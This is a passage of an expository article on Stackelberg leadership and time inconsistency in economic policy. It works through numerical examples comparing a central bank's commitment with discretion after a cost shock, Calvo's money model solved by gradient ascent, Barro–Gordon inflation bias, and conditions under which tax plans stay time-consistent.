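In 1972, C. I. Chen and Jose Cruz extended von Stackelberg's idea to games played over time, in an article that included an economic example. Simaan and Cruz developed the theory in *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (1973). In a second article that year, *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, they showed that the leader's strategy need not satisfy Bellman's principle of optimality. Simaan, who was Cruz's doctoral student, told Chatelain and Ralf that Cruz at first had some doubt about the result and that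 long discussions convinced them both. The US Air Force paid for part of the work.

Kydland, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was studying similar games with a dominant player. His article *Noncooperative and Dominant Player Solutions in Discrete Dynamic Games* (1975) came from his dissertation. In a passage that Chatelain and Ralf quote, he wrote that one section "does not really offer any new results" for game theory, and referred readers to Simaan and Cruz. He returned to the dominant-player problem in a 1977 article. By then Simaan was teaching at the University of Pittsburgh, about five minutes' walk from Carnegie Mellon, but he discovered the economists' work only several years later.

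### Open-loop, closed-loop and feedback solutions

The engineers distinguished several Stackelberg solutions by what the leader can observe and when it chooses. Zheng, Basar and Cruz (1984), in *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems*, define them as follows:

- In an open-loop solution, both players choose complete time paths at the start.
- In a closed-loop solution, the leader commits at the start to a rule that can depend on everything that has happened so far.
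- In a feedback solution, the leader's action depends only on the current state, and the rest of the strategy must be a Stackelberg solution again from every date onwards.

In the two-period tax example, the open-loop solution is the plan with two taxes of 10%, and the feedback solution is the worse outcome that results when the government chooses late.

A closed-loop government could do better than either if it could see what each household does. It could announce a tax of 9% on both savings and work for any household that saves 1 and works 1, and 100% for any other household. Everyone would comply, revenue would be 0.18 and welfare would be 0.820, as with a lump-sum tax. Zheng and colleagues give general conditions for this kind of result, namely that the leader can detect what the follower does and can threaten a severe enough punishment. But if the government's rule depended only on average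 saving and work, each household would treat the rates as given, and the highest welfare the government could achieve would again be 0.810.

Closed-loop problems are also much harder to solve, because the follower's problem changes with the form of the leader's rule. Basar and Olsder (1980) write that these problems remained a challenge long after the open-loop case had found applications.

Ramsey policy is the open-loop solution. With shocks, the plan specifies a choice for every history of shocks, which matches the definition of an open-loop solution under uncertainty in Kydland's *Decentralized Stabilization Policies* (1976). Miller and Salmon's *Policy Coordination and Dynamic Games* (1985) likewise compares an open-loop leader to a government that announces its policy to forward-looking markets.

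The formula $u_t=-Fy_t$ gives the open-loop plan, even though engineers would call it a feedback rule. The plan is open-loop because $y_t$ includes $x_t$, which reflects the leader's past promises. In a feedback Stackelberg solution, the leader can respond only to $z_t$. Miller and Salmon obtain a time-consistent policy for two countries with a floating exchange rate in this way, by dropping the multiplier on the exchange rate and requiring the exchange rate to be a fixed function of the predetermined variables.

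In the 1970s, both the engineers and Kydland thought the feedback solution was the better description of policy. In *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, Cruz (1975) recommended it for a stabilisation problem that Kydland and Prescott had presented at a conference in 1973. Kydland used it in 1976 for a small model of the American economy in which the fiscal authorities set the deficit and the Federal Reserve, as follower, sets the interest rate. Moving first each period lowered the fiscal authorities' loss by about 3.5% and the Federal Reserve's loss slightly. Kydland rejected the open-loop solution because the leader would not want to carry out the rest of its plan, and he thought the players must foresee this in equilibrium.

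Kydland's 1977 article also contained the idea for a compromise, which Chen and Zadrozny later worked out in *An Anticipative Feedback Solution for the Infinite-Horizon, Linear-Quadratic, Dynamic, Stackelberg Game*. Their leader follows a consistent feedback rule but still takes some account of how the follower anticipates it. The leader does worse than under the open-loop plan but does not need to bind itself to a plan it would later want to change.

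## A worked example: inflation after a rise in firms' costs

A central bank faces a leader's problem when firms consider future inflation as they set prices. The standard small model has one jump variable, one shock and one instrument, so both the Ramsey plan and the outcome under discretion can be worked out by hand.

### The Phillips curve

Let $\pi_t$ be inflation in quarter $t$, in percentage points above target, and let $u_t$ be the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its efficient level. The new Keynesian Phillips curve is

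$$\pi_t=\beta\,E_t\pi_{t+1}+\kappa u_t+z_t,$$

where $E_t\pi_{t+1}$ is the inflation that firms expect next quarter and $z_t$ is a shock to their costs that leaves the efficient level of output unchanged. Each firm can change its price only now and then, so a firm that can do so today also allows for the inflation it expects before its next chance. Inflation is therefore the jump variable. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that inflation today is the discounted sum of all current and expected future values of $\kappa u_t+z_t$.

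Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *Imperfect Credibility versus No Credibility of Optimal Monetary Policy*, take their numbers from a textbook by Jordi Galí. Two thirds of firms keep their price unchanged in any quarter, so a price lasts three quarters on average. The elasticity of substitution between goods, $\varepsilon$, is 6, and $\beta$ is 0.99. With Galí's assumptions about work and production, these values give $\kappa=0.1275$. The shock starts at 1 and shrinks by 20% each quarter. A shock of 1 would raise quarterly inflation by one percentage point if the output gap and expectations stayed the same.

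The central bank minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\Big(\pi_t^2+\frac{\kappa}{\varepsilon}u_t^2\Big).$$

The weight $\kappa/\varepsilon$ is only 0.02125, so an output gap of almost 7% does as much harm as one percentage point of quarterly inflation. This weight comes from household welfare. When prices rise at different times, similar goods sell at different prices and people buy the wrong mix, which does more harm when the goods are close substitutes. Recent work such as *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the same weight.

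Real central banks set an interest rate, not the output gap. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, explains why it is harmless here to treat the output gap as the policy maker's choice. As long as the interest rate can take any value required, one can first find the best paths of inflation and output, then use the economy's demand equation to find the interest rates that produce them.

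### The best plan

Suppose the central bank plans a slightly lower output gap in quarter $t$. This lowers inflation in quarter $t$ by $\kappa$ per unit. It also lowers inflation in quarter $t-1$ by $\beta\kappa$, because firms foresee it, and in quarter $t-2$ by $\beta^2\kappa$, and so on back to quarter 0. The earlier effects are smaller, but the loss function gives earlier quarters more weight, and the two adjustments cancel exactly. The benefit is therefore proportional to the sum of inflation over all quarters up to $t$. Setting it equal to the cost of the lower output gap gives

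$$u_t=-\varepsilon(\pi_0+\pi_1+\dots+\pi_t),$$

or, in the form that Chatelain and Ralf derive with multipliers,

$$u_0=-\varepsilon\pi_0,\qquad u_t=u_{t-1}-\varepsilon\pi_t\quad\text{for } t\ge1.$$

The sum of past inflation is the rise in the price level relative to the path it would have followed at target inflation. Under the plan, the output gap is always −6 times that rise.

Using these conditions to replace inflation in the Phillips curve gives an equation in the output gap alone:

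$$0.99\,u_{t+1}-2.755\,u_t+u_{t-1}=6z_t.$$

Its roots are 0.429 and 2.354. The terminal condition rules out the larger one, which leaves

$$u_t=0.429\,u_{t-1}-3.901\,z_t,\qquad u_{-1}=0.$$

Since $u_{t-1}=u_t+6\pi_t$, the same policy can be written in terms of current inflation and the shock:

$$u_t=4.51\,\pi_t-6.83\,z_t.$$

This is the regulator's feedback rule, which *A Simple Algorithm for Solving Ramsey Optimal Policy with Exogenous Forcing Variables* obtains from the Riccati and Sylvester equations. For a shock of 1, the plan is as follows.

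| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.650 | 0.149 | −0.040 | −0.100 | −0.110 | −0.100 | −0.086 |
| Output gap | −3.90 | −4.79 | −4.55 | −3.95 | −3.29 | −2.69 | −2.18 |
| Price level | 0.650 | 0.799 | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.549 | 0.449 | 0.363 |

Inflation is below target from quarter 2 onwards, although the shock is still pushing costs up. The central bank keeps output low enough for long enough to undo the whole rise in the price level. Because firms expect this, they raise their prices less in quarter 0. If the output gap in quarter 0 were the same but firms expected inflation of 0.82 in quarter 1, inflation would start at 1.32 instead of 0.65.

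### Choosing afresh each quarter

The figure of 0.82 is what firms expect under discretion. The central bank takes such expectations as given and, since earlier quarters are over, compares the cost of a lower output gap with the benefit to current inflation alone. It sets

$$u_t=-6\pi_t$$

in every quarter. This is the plan's condition for quarter 0, applied again at each later date. Output now responds to inflation rather than to the accumulated rise in prices, so once inflation has passed the central bank does nothing to bring the price level back.

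Woodford finds the outcome by assuming a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each decision depends only on what still matters for the future. Here only the current shock still matters, so inflation must equal some number $a$ times $z_t$, and firms expect inflation of $0.8\,a z_t$ next quarter. Substituting both into the Phillips curve gives $a=0.792a-0.765a+1$, so $a=1/0.973=1.028$.

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
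|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.028 | 0.822 | 0.658 | 0.526 | 0.421 | 0.337 | 0.269 |
| Output gap | −6.17 | −4.93 | −3.95 | −3.16 | −2.53 | −2.02 | −1.62 |
| Price level | 1.028 | 1.850 | 2.508 | 3.034 | 3.455 | 3.792 | 4.061 |

The price level rises permanently by 5.14%. Even in quarter 0, inflation is higher than under the plan, although the central bank reduces output by more. This is explained by the terms of the Phillips curve in that quarter.

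| | Cost shock | Effect of output gap | Effect of expected inflation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 | −0.497 | 0.147 | 0.650 |
| Discretion | 1 | −0.786 | 0.814 | 1.028 |

Interest rates differ even more. In the usual demand equation, with Galí's logarithmic utility, households spend less today if the real interest rate is above its natural level or if they expect output to be lower next quarter. Under discretion, the central bank starts by raising the quarterly interest rate 2.06 points above its natural level. Under the plan, the rate starts 0.74 points below that level and is above it only from quarter 1 onwards. Output still falls at once, because households foresee a long period of low income. This result depends heavily on their foresight, and a real central bank would probably hesitate to cut its interest rate just as inflation rose.

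### Comparing the losses

Two simpler policies are useful for comparison. If the central bank ignored the shock and kept output at its efficient level, inflation would start at 4.81. If it committed to keeping inflation at target throughout, the output gap would have to be −7.84 in quarter 0.

| Policy | Loss from inflation | Loss from output gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the best plan | 0.249 | 1.095 | 1.344 |
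| Commitment to zero inflation | 0 | 1.784 | 1.784 |
| Discretion | 1.441 | 1.103 | 2.544 |
| No response | 31.54 | 0 | 31.54 |

(Chatelain and Ralf report totals of 2.688 and 5.09 for the plan and for discretion because they leave out the ½ in the loss function.)

The loss under discretion is 89% higher than under the plan, and almost all of the difference comes from inflation. The plan still involves a recession, with slightly more lost output in total, but spreads it more evenly, so the quadratic loss from output is nearly the same.

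Discretion is also worse than a commitment to zero inflation, a crude policy that ignores lost output. But a central bank free to choose again would not stick to zero inflation either. If firms expected zero inflation next quarter, the bank would let current inflation rise to 0.57 to reduce the loss of output.

The 89% depends on the parameters. With the other parameters unchanged, the loss under discretion is 32% higher than under the plan if the shock lasts a single quarter, 58% higher if half of the shock remains after each quarter, and 105% higher if nine tenths does. Expectations matter more when the shock lasts longer. Chatelain and Ralf instead vary $\varepsilon$, which also changes $\kappa$ and the weight on output. The extra loss is 73% when goods are almost perfect substitutes and 141% when $\varepsilon$ is close to 1.

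The results so far assume that the central bank does not try to push output above its efficient level. Woodford also considers a bank that does. If it aimed for an output gap of 1%, discretion would add about 0.16 points to inflation in every quarter, even without shocks. The plan would add 0.10 points in quarter 0, and the extra inflation would then die away.

### What the shock stands for

A more basic doubt is that economists add $z_t$ to the Phillips curve from outside the model. *The New Keynesian approach to monetary policy analysis* (2016) lists the search for relevant sources of such policy trade-offs among the challenges for this family of models. The value of commitment depends on the source. In *On the unimportance of commitment for monetary policy* (2023), the trade-off between inflation and output arises from disturbances that affect two sectors differently, with no separate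 cost shock, and the gains from commitment are zero or negligible. The large gap between 1.34 and 2.54 therefore applies to one particular kind of persistent shock and is not a general estimate of the value of commitment.

Tariffs are one possible source of such a shock. Werning, Lorenzoni and Guerrieri (2025), in *Tariffs as Cost-Push Shocks*, show that in a small open economy with balanced trade, a tariff on imported inputs shifts the Phillips curve exactly as $z_t$ does. The tariff raises firms' costs but, to a first approximation, does not change the level of output that is best for welfare, so the central bank can no longer achieve both that output and stable prices.

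Werning and colleagues mainly study a permanent tariff, for which the best plan differs from the plan for a temporary shock. If the shock in the example stayed at 1 forever, the best plan would lower the output gap to −4.48 in quarter 0, −6.40 in quarter 1 and eventually −7.84. Inflation would be 0.75, 0.32 and 0.14 in the first three quarters and would never fall below target, so the price level would remain 1.31% higher. The central bank reverses the rise in prices only when the shock fades. Werning and colleagues also find temporary inflation and a gradual fall in output.

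*The optimal monetary policy response to tariffs* argues against treating a tariff as a standard cost shock. After a standard cost shock, the central bank always holds output below the efficient level. In the paper's model, the best policy after a tariff raises employment if households are sufficiently reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In both articles the central bank accepts some extra inflation, so they differ mainly on how output and employment should respond.

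### If initial inflation were inherited

*Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* uses the same model for a thought experiment. Suppose that inflation in quarter 0 were a fact inherited from the past, like the level of a reservoir. One can rearrange the Phillips curve, leaving out new shocks, as a law of motion:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\frac{\pi_t-\kappa u_t-z_t}{\beta}.$$

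The central bank now plays a game against nature but, as with the engineer's machine, the best rule is still the leader's, $u_t=4.51\,\pi_t-6.83\,z_t$.

To compare starting values, one needs the loss from any initial inflation rate and shock. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *The Welfare of Ramsey Optimal Policy Facing Auto-Regressive Shocks*, obtain it by solving a single Riccati equation for inflation and the shock together:

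$$\tfrac12\left(1.752\,\pi_0^2-2.278\,\pi_0z_0+3.429\,z_0^2\right).$$

Solving separate Riccati and Sylvester equations finds the best policy but not its loss, because it does not give the last coefficient. Without the last term, the plan's calculated loss would be negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

For a shock of 1, four inherited inflation rates lead to these outcomes:

| Inflation in quarter 0 | Multiplier on inflation | Output gap in quarter 0 | Inflation in quarter 1 | Total loss |
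|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.139 | −6.83 | −0.130 | 1.714 |
| 0.650 | 0 | −3.90 | 0.149 | 1.344 |
| 1.028 | 0.661 | −2.20 | 0.311 | 1.469 |
| 2 | 2.365 | 2.19 | 0.728 | 2.940 |

In the game against nature, history determines the row, and the output gap jumps to the value the rule prescribes for it. A Stackelberg leader instead chooses the row at 0.650, where the multiplier is zero.

The third row starts from the same inflation rate as discretion, but its total loss is 1.469 instead of 2.544. So only about 0.12 of the extra loss of 1.20 under discretion comes from starting with too much inflation, and the rest comes from what the central bank does afterwards.

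Higher inherited inflation calls for higher output because $\kappa u_t$ has a minus sign in the law of motion. If current inflation is fixed, a larger output gap accounts for more of it, so expected future inflation accounts for less. That makes sense as algebra but not as a description of an economy where inflation has momentum. In the older "accelerationist" Phillips curve, high output raises future inflation, and Chatelain and Ralf note that the best response to inflation then has the opposite sign.

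They also describe the leader's instrument as predetermined, in contrast to the instrument that jumps in the game against nature. The output gap under the plan also falls as soon as the shock arrives, but they call it predetermined because the plan ties it to its own previous value, which counts as zero before quarter 0. In quarter 1, for instance, the plan sets the output gap at −4.79. Of this, −3.12 comes from the shock remaining in that quarter and −1.67 from the commitment made in quarter 0.

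## Why the leader would later abandon the plan

In quarter 1 of the cost-shock example, the plan requires the central bank to keep output 1.67% lower than the remaining shock alone would justify. The bank promised this to reduce inflation in quarter 0. By quarter 1 it already has that benefit, so keeping the promise would only make it worse off.

### Starting again after the cost shock

The multiplier on inflation is zero in quarter 0. In every later quarter of the plan, it equals minus the total rise in prices up to the previous quarter. In quarter 1 it is −0.65, so slightly higher inflation would now reduce the loss.

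A central bank that made a new plan in quarter 1 would set the multiplier back to zero. The shock would have shrunk to 0.8 by then, so the new plan would be the old one multiplied by 0.8. Inflation would be 0.52 instead of the promised 0.15, and the output gap would be −3.12 instead of −4.79. The remaining loss would fall from 0.98 to 0.86.

The same calculation works for later quarters. Each row of the table assumes that the bank has kept to the original plan until then.

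| Quarter of the new plan | Multiplier under the old plan | Inflation, old plan | Inflation, new plan | Remaining loss, old plan | Remaining loss, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.650 | 0.149 | 0.520 | 0.981 | 0.860 |
| 2 | −0.799 | −0.040 | 0.416 | 0.733 | 0.551 |
| 3 | −0.759 | −0.100 | 0.333 | 0.517 | 0.352 |
| 4 | −0.659 | −0.110 | 0.266 | 0.349 | 0.226 |

The gain from starting again equals the multiplier squared, divided by 3.504 (twice the coefficient of 1.752 on squared inflation in the loss formula). The gain is largest in quarter 2, just after the price level peaks. As a share of the remaining loss, it grows from 12% in quarter 1 to 35% in quarter 4, because the shock fades faster than the promises made in response to it.

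All of this assumes that firms believe the new plan and had not expected it. The total loss from quarter 0 onwards depends heavily on both assumptions.

| What the central bank does | What firms expected | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a new plan in quarter 1 and keeps it | The original plan | 1.22 |
| Keeps the original plan | The original plan | 1.34 |
| Makes a new plan in quarter 1 and keeps it | Exactly that | 1.50 |
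| Makes a new plan every quarter | Exactly that | 2.54 |

The last row shows discretion. In the third row the central bank breaks its promise only once, but firms foresee this, so they expect inflation of 0.52 in quarter 1 and raise their prices more in quarter 0.

### Why the follower's plan stays consistent

Unlike the leader, the small firm that faced a path of tax rates has no temptation to change its plan. It inherits its capital and takes the announced taxes as given, so recalculating later would give the same plan, as it did for the reservoir operator.

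No one at date 0 based a decision on what this one firm would do at date 2, so the firm has no earlier benefit that it could keep while changing its plan. If the government abandons the announced taxes, the firm will also revise its plan, but only because its circumstances have changed.

This depends on the firm being small. A national trade union whose future wage claims affect what employers do today would also be making promises, and could be tempted to break them.

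### Calvo's money model

Guillermo Calvo's 1978 article on optimal monetary policy gives an especially clear example, because no predetermined variable in his economy affects welfare. A later government inherits only its predecessor's promises. Sargent and Yang (2025) solve a version with linear equations and a quadratic objective in *Machine Learning a Ramsey Plan*.

The government controls $u_t$, the growth rate of the money supply. Let $\pi_t$ be the inflation rate between dates $t$ and $t+1$. People hold less money, measured by what it can buy, when they expect prices to rise. A parameter $\alpha$ measures how sensitive they are to expected inflation. With $\alpha=1$, their demand for money implies

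$$\pi_t=\tfrac12u_t+\tfrac12\pi_{t+1}=\tfrac12u_t+\tfrac14u_{t+1}+\tfrac18u_{t+2}+\dots$$

Inflation is thus a weighted average of current and future money growth. The government weighs the benefit of falling prices to people who hold money against the harm done by the taxes it needs to withdraw money. Welfare in each period is

$$1-0.5\,\pi_t-1.5\,\pi_t^2-u_t^2,$$

and the government discounts later periods with $\beta=0.85$. The last term is the cost of the taxes, $cu_t^2/2$ with $c=2$. If that cost were zero, the best policy would be deflation of 16.7% per period.

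Withdrawing money at date 5 imposes a cost only at date 5, but it lowers inflation at date 5 and at every earlier date. The government at date 0 counts all those effects. Discounted to the date of the withdrawal, the effect on inflation per unit of money withdrawn is 0.5 for a withdrawal at date 0, 0.79 at date 1 and 0.97 at date 2, and it approaches 1.21 for distant dates. The plan therefore starts gently and becomes stricter.

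| Date | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money growth | −6.45% | −9.03% | −10.07% | −10.48% | −10.65% | −10.76% |
| Inflation | −8.07% | −9.68% | −10.33% | −10.59% | −10.69% | −10.76% |
| Welfare from this date on | 6.8358 | 6.8346 | 6.8334 | 6.8328 | 6.8325 | 6.8324 |

A government that restarted at date 5 would count only 0.5 for a withdrawal at that date, because earlier inflation is over. It would return to −6.45% and announce the whole sequence again. Since the economy has no predetermined variables, every restart is worth the same 6.8358, while the value of continuing the old plan falls from date to date.

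### Finding the plan by gradient ascent

The Riccati equation gives these numbers directly, but Sargent and Yang first calculate them without using any of the problem's structure. They represent the path of money growth by 40 numbers, the last of which applies forever. A short program takes the 40 numbers, calculates the inflation rates they imply and adds up discounted welfare. The rest is a standard procedure from machine learning:

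1. Start with money growth of zero at every date.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how much welfare would change if each of the 40 numbers rose slightly. Software derives it automatically from the program.
3. Move all 40 numbers in the direction that raises welfare, using an optimiser called Adam that adapts the size of each step.
4. Repeat until the gradient is almost zero.

In the companion lecture, QuantEcon's *Machine Learning a Ramsey Plan*, this takes 289 steps and about 0.6 seconds, and the result matches the Riccati solution to about six decimal places. The first step happens to set every number to −0.1, the best constant rate, so the other 288 steps only vary money growth over time.

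The method is reliable here because the objective has a single peak, but a simpler one would suffice. Welfare is a quadratic function of the 40 numbers, so the conditions for a maximum are 40 linear equations, which Sargent and Yang also solve in an appendix.

Gradient ascent treats the whole path as one decision made at date 0, so it suits a leader who commits. But it produces a list of numbers rather than a rule, and the list alone doesn't show what a government at date 7 needs to know to continue the plan.

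### What the regressions could not settle

To look for a rule, Sargent and Yang treat the calculated path as data and run regressions on it. A regression finds the line that best predicts one variable from another. Predicting inflation from money growth, they get

$$\pi_t=-0.0403+0.6252\,u_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=-0.0645+0.4005\,u_t,$$

and both lines fit perfectly. The obvious reading is that money growth follows its own law of motion and inflation responds to it. But the regressions also fit perfectly the other way round:

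$$u_t=0.0645+1.5995\,\pi_t,\qquad \pi_{t+1}=-0.0645+0.4005\,\pi_t.$$

Inflation now seems to follow its own law of motion, and the government seems to adjust money growth in response, as a central bank with an inflation target might.

More data from the same plan would not show which variable drives it. Both variables approach −10.76%, and each closes about 60% of its remaining distance every period, so their distances stay proportional and either variable predicts the other without error. Answering that question requires knowing what would happen away from the path, where the regressions have no observations.

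Sargent and Yang prefer the version based on inflation for Chang's reason, which is that future policy affects people's demand for money only through the inflation they expect. A later government therefore needs to know only what inflation its predecessor promised.

A calculation away from the path confirms this. The regressions also produce two curves for the welfare that remains at each date:

$$6.8052-0.7580\,\pi-4.6991\,\pi^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6.8281-0.2370\,u-1.8369\,u^2.$$

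If the government has to deliver zero inflation at date 0 but is otherwise free, the best welfare it can achieve is 6.8052, exactly as the first curve predicts. If it instead has to leave the money supply unchanged at date 0 and is free afterwards, it can achieve 6.8302, but the second curve predicts 6.8281. The equations based on inflation describe the government's problem from any starting promise, whereas those based on money growth hold only along this one path.

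The whole future path of money growth determines inflation today, and the inflation the government has promised determines how much money it should withdraw today.

### What each way of choosing is worth

Sargent and Yang (2024), in *Ramsey Plan for Calvo’s Model*, compare the plan with a commitment to a single rate of money growth forever and with discretion. With $u_1=0.5$ and $u_2=3$ for the two coefficients in people's utility from money, the rates are

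$$-\frac{\alpha u_1}{\alpha^2u_2+c}=-10\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{\alpha u_1}{\alpha^2u_2+(1+\alpha)c}=-7.14\%.$$

The only difference is the factor $1+\alpha$ on the cost of taxes. A government under discretion bears the whole cost of withdrawing money but counts only the half of the effect that falls on current inflation.

| Policy | Money growth | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey plan from date 0 | −6.45%, falling to −10.76% | 6.8358 |
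| Best constant rate | −10% | 6.8333 |
| The plan's limiting rate from date 0 | −10.76% | 6.8324 |
| Choice period by period | −7.14% | 6.8197 |
| No change in the money supply | 0 | 6.6667 |

The differences look tiny because most of the total comes from the constant 1 in each period's welfare. Discretion achieves about nine tenths of the plan's welfare gain over leaving the money supply alone. In this example, the leader has an incentive to abandon the plan, but lack of commitment does not reduce welfare much.

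The policy in the third row, which follows the plan's limiting rate from the start, is worth less than the policy in the second. Some economists still recommend it because it never changes, and they call this approach a "timeless perspective". It is worth less because the limiting rate includes withdrawals that keep promises to earlier dates, and a government that begins with that rate has no earlier dates to benefit. From date 3 onwards, the rest of the original plan is also worth less than the best constant rate, so even a government that had to choose one rate forever would then prefer to leave the plan.

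The constant rate also requires commitment. If people expected −10% in all later periods, a government free to choose this period's rate would withdraw only 6.4%.

The ranking of the first three rows does not depend on the quadratic objective. Sargent and Yang (2025), in *Machine Learning Calvo's Optimal Plan*, repeat the exercise with logarithmic utility and again find that the plan's tail is worth less than the best constant rate. Linear regressions no longer fit perfectly, so they add squares, cubes and fourth powers. They also shorten the period to a thousandth of its original length to approximate Calvo's continuous-time model. The plan then starts with higher money growth and ends with lower.

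### A different problem: inflation bias

Many economists first meet time inconsistency in another model, which Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983. In that model, the policy maker wants output above its natural level, and only unexpected inflation can raise it.

For example, let the output gap equal inflation minus expected inflation, and let the policy maker aim for a gap of 2%. The loss is half the sum of squared inflation and the squared difference between the gap and 2%. If people expect zero inflation, the policy maker chooses 1%, output rises by 1% and the loss is 1. But people who understand this will expect 2% inflation, the only rate they can expect without being wrong, because at that rate the policy maker no longer gains from a surprise. Output is then at its natural level and the loss is 4. A binding promise of zero inflation would have given the same output and a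 loss of 2.

Chatelain and Ralf insist, with good reason, that this inflation bias is distinct from the dynamic inconsistency in Calvo's model, although in both cases people form expectations before the policy maker acts.

The Barro–Gordon policy maker is tempted to abandon its plan because it aims for output above the natural level. If it aimed for natural output, the inflation bias would disappear and discretion would give the best outcome. The central bank in the cost-shock example is tempted to leave its plan even though it already aims for the efficient level of output.

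Another difference is how periods are connected. The Barro–Gordon model is static, so running it every year only repeats the same one-year problem. A government that could make a new binding promise before people formed their expectations for the coming year would promise zero inflation again. In the cost-shock example, no such moment exists after quarter 0, because prices in each quarter have already responded to what firms expected of all later quarters. Even a government able to bind itself would therefore choose a different plan from the one it inherited.

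A real central bank could have both problems at once, as the central bank does in Woodford's variant of the cost-shock model, where it aims for an output gap of 1%.

### Plans the leader would keep

The leader's plan is sometimes consistent. Suppose a household has 10 units, gets logarithmic utility from consumption now and later, and weights the two equally. The government will tax the household's savings to pay for a public good. A higher tax makes saving less rewarding, which encourages the household to consume now. It also makes the household poorer later, which encourages it to save. With logarithmic utility these effects cancel, so the household saves 5 units at any tax rate below 100%.

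In the earlier two-period tax example, a higher tax on savings reduced saving. Here it does not, so the government loses nothing by waiting until people have saved. If people value the public good in the same logarithmic way, the best tax is 50% whether the government chooses it before or after they save.

Xie (1997), in *On Time Inconsistency*, found the same thing in a model with an infinite horizon. Each household produces $A$ units of output a year per unit of capital, pays an income tax and has logarithmic utility from consumption and from a public good. It discounts the future at rate $\rho$. Its shadow price of capital is $1/(\rho k)$, where $k$ is its current capital, so the price does not depend on any future tax. The household always consumes $\rho k$, and the best tax rate is $\rho/(2A)$ at every date.

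With $A=10\%$ and $\rho=4\%$, for example, the tax is 20%, households consume 4% of their capital each year, and capital grows by 4% a year. A government that starts again after ten years finds more capital but still sets the tax at 20%.

Xie mainly challenged an assumption in earlier proofs by economists such as Christophe Chamley, that the leader's multiplier on the follower's shadow price must be zero at date 0 because the shadow price is free to jump. Xie showed that this condition is necessary only if the leader's policy can move the shadow price. In his example, capital alone determines the shadow price. The multiplier can be set to zero at date 0 and then move away from zero, which is normally a sign that the leader will be tempted to abandon the plan, but here the government never wants to change the tax.

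His second example is closer to Chamley's model, with government debt and taxes on both capital income and wages. The best plan taxes capital income at 100% until some date $T$ and never taxes wages. $T$ is about 5.1 years if households start with wealth of 10, the government starts with no debt and spends 0.1 a year, and the interest and discount rates are both 5%. By date $T$, the government has saved enough to cover its spending with interest. The household's shadow price again depends only on its wealth, even though the plan seems to give the government a reason to break its promises.

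Karp and Lee (2003), in *Time-Consistent Policies*, proved a more general result for models of this kind. If the government cannot achieve the ideal outcome, its plan is consistent if and only if current consumption does not depend on current or future tax policy. The "if" part follows from Bellman's principle, because when consumption depends only on capital, the government inherits everything relevant to its decision and is playing a game against nature.

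Karp and Lee also showed how to design a tax with this property. Suppose the tax is $b(k)\,\tau_t$, where the schedule $b(k)$ is fixed and the government chooses only the rate $\tau_t$. The plan is consistent if the tax reduces everyone's utility by the same amount, which requires a schedule that takes more from people who value a unit of wealth less. They concluded that consistent plans are more common than most economists think.

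With an ordinary proportional income tax, Xie's result requires the curvature of utility to equal the exponent on capital in production. Economists usually put that exponent near one third and the curvature at 1 or more, so a match would be a coincidence. A specially designed tax schedule removes the need for a match, but then someone has to stop the government from changing the schedule. Karp and Lee therefore call such plans "conditionally time-consistent". They add that a consistent plan may still fail if capital departs from its expected path, unless the best tax rate is the same constant from every starting point.

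Mino, who worked on the same class of games, lists further counterexamples by Lansing and by Long and Shimomura. In all the exceptions, the leader cannot influence the follower's shadow price. The leader can influence it in the monetary examples, where future policy directly affects inflation today.

Cellini and Lambertini (2004), in *Time consistent fiscal policies in a Ramsey economy*, raise a different objection to the tax examples. If the model has only one household, that household receives all of the public good its taxes pay for, so it could choose the best policy itself, without a government. With several households, each has a reason to leave paying for the public good to the others, and Cellini and Lambertini find that the government's plan is then still consistent. The objection seems to matter little for Xie's model, which has a continuum of households that each take the public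 good as given. Their calculation still shows that a consistent plan need not be ideal. With the numbers above, a planner who could dictate consumption would keep the 20% tax but halve consumption to 2% of capital, and capital would grow by 6% a year instead of 4%.

A plan can also be consistent because the leader's instruments are strong enough to achieve the ideal outcome. Martín-Herrán and Rubio's *On Coincidence of Feedback and Global Stackelberg Equilibria* studies a regulator with a separate tax or subsidy for each of several players. The regulator can either announce a rule for these at date 0 or choose their levels again at each date. The paper proves that both approaches lead to the same policy whenever the instruments achieve the efficient outcome.

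In one example, a manufacturer advertises a brand but receives only part of the revenue, and the retailer gets the rest. The manufacturer therefore advertises too little. The regulator pays the manufacturer a subsidy equal to the retailer's share of the gain from advertising. It has no reason to change the subsidy later because the outcome is already the best possible.

This requires one instrument for each decision that needs correcting, and the regulator must be able to pay subsidies without raising the money through harmful taxes. The second condition matters a great deal in Calvo's model. If collecting taxes cost nothing ($c=0$), both formulas above would give money growth of −16.7%, the planned rate would be the same at every date, and no later government would want to change it.

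## What could hold the leader to the plan

A plan that later policy makers would rather replace will last only if something in the game changes. Economists have tried limiting how long promises last, having the policy maker honour promises it never made, letting the public punish broken promises, and giving the decision to someone else.

### A plan that may be replaced

Under quasi-commitment, a plan survives each period with probability $q$, so it lasts $1/(1-q)$ periods on average. When it ends, a new optimal plan replaces it. Roberds (1986), in *Models of Policy under Stochastic Replanning*, studied a series of administrations that replace each other at random. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, developed the idea for central banks and named it. In their version, everyone knows $q$, all central bankers have the same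 aims, and each can bind herself but not her successors.

In the cost-shock example, a central banker who takes office in quarter 0 solves

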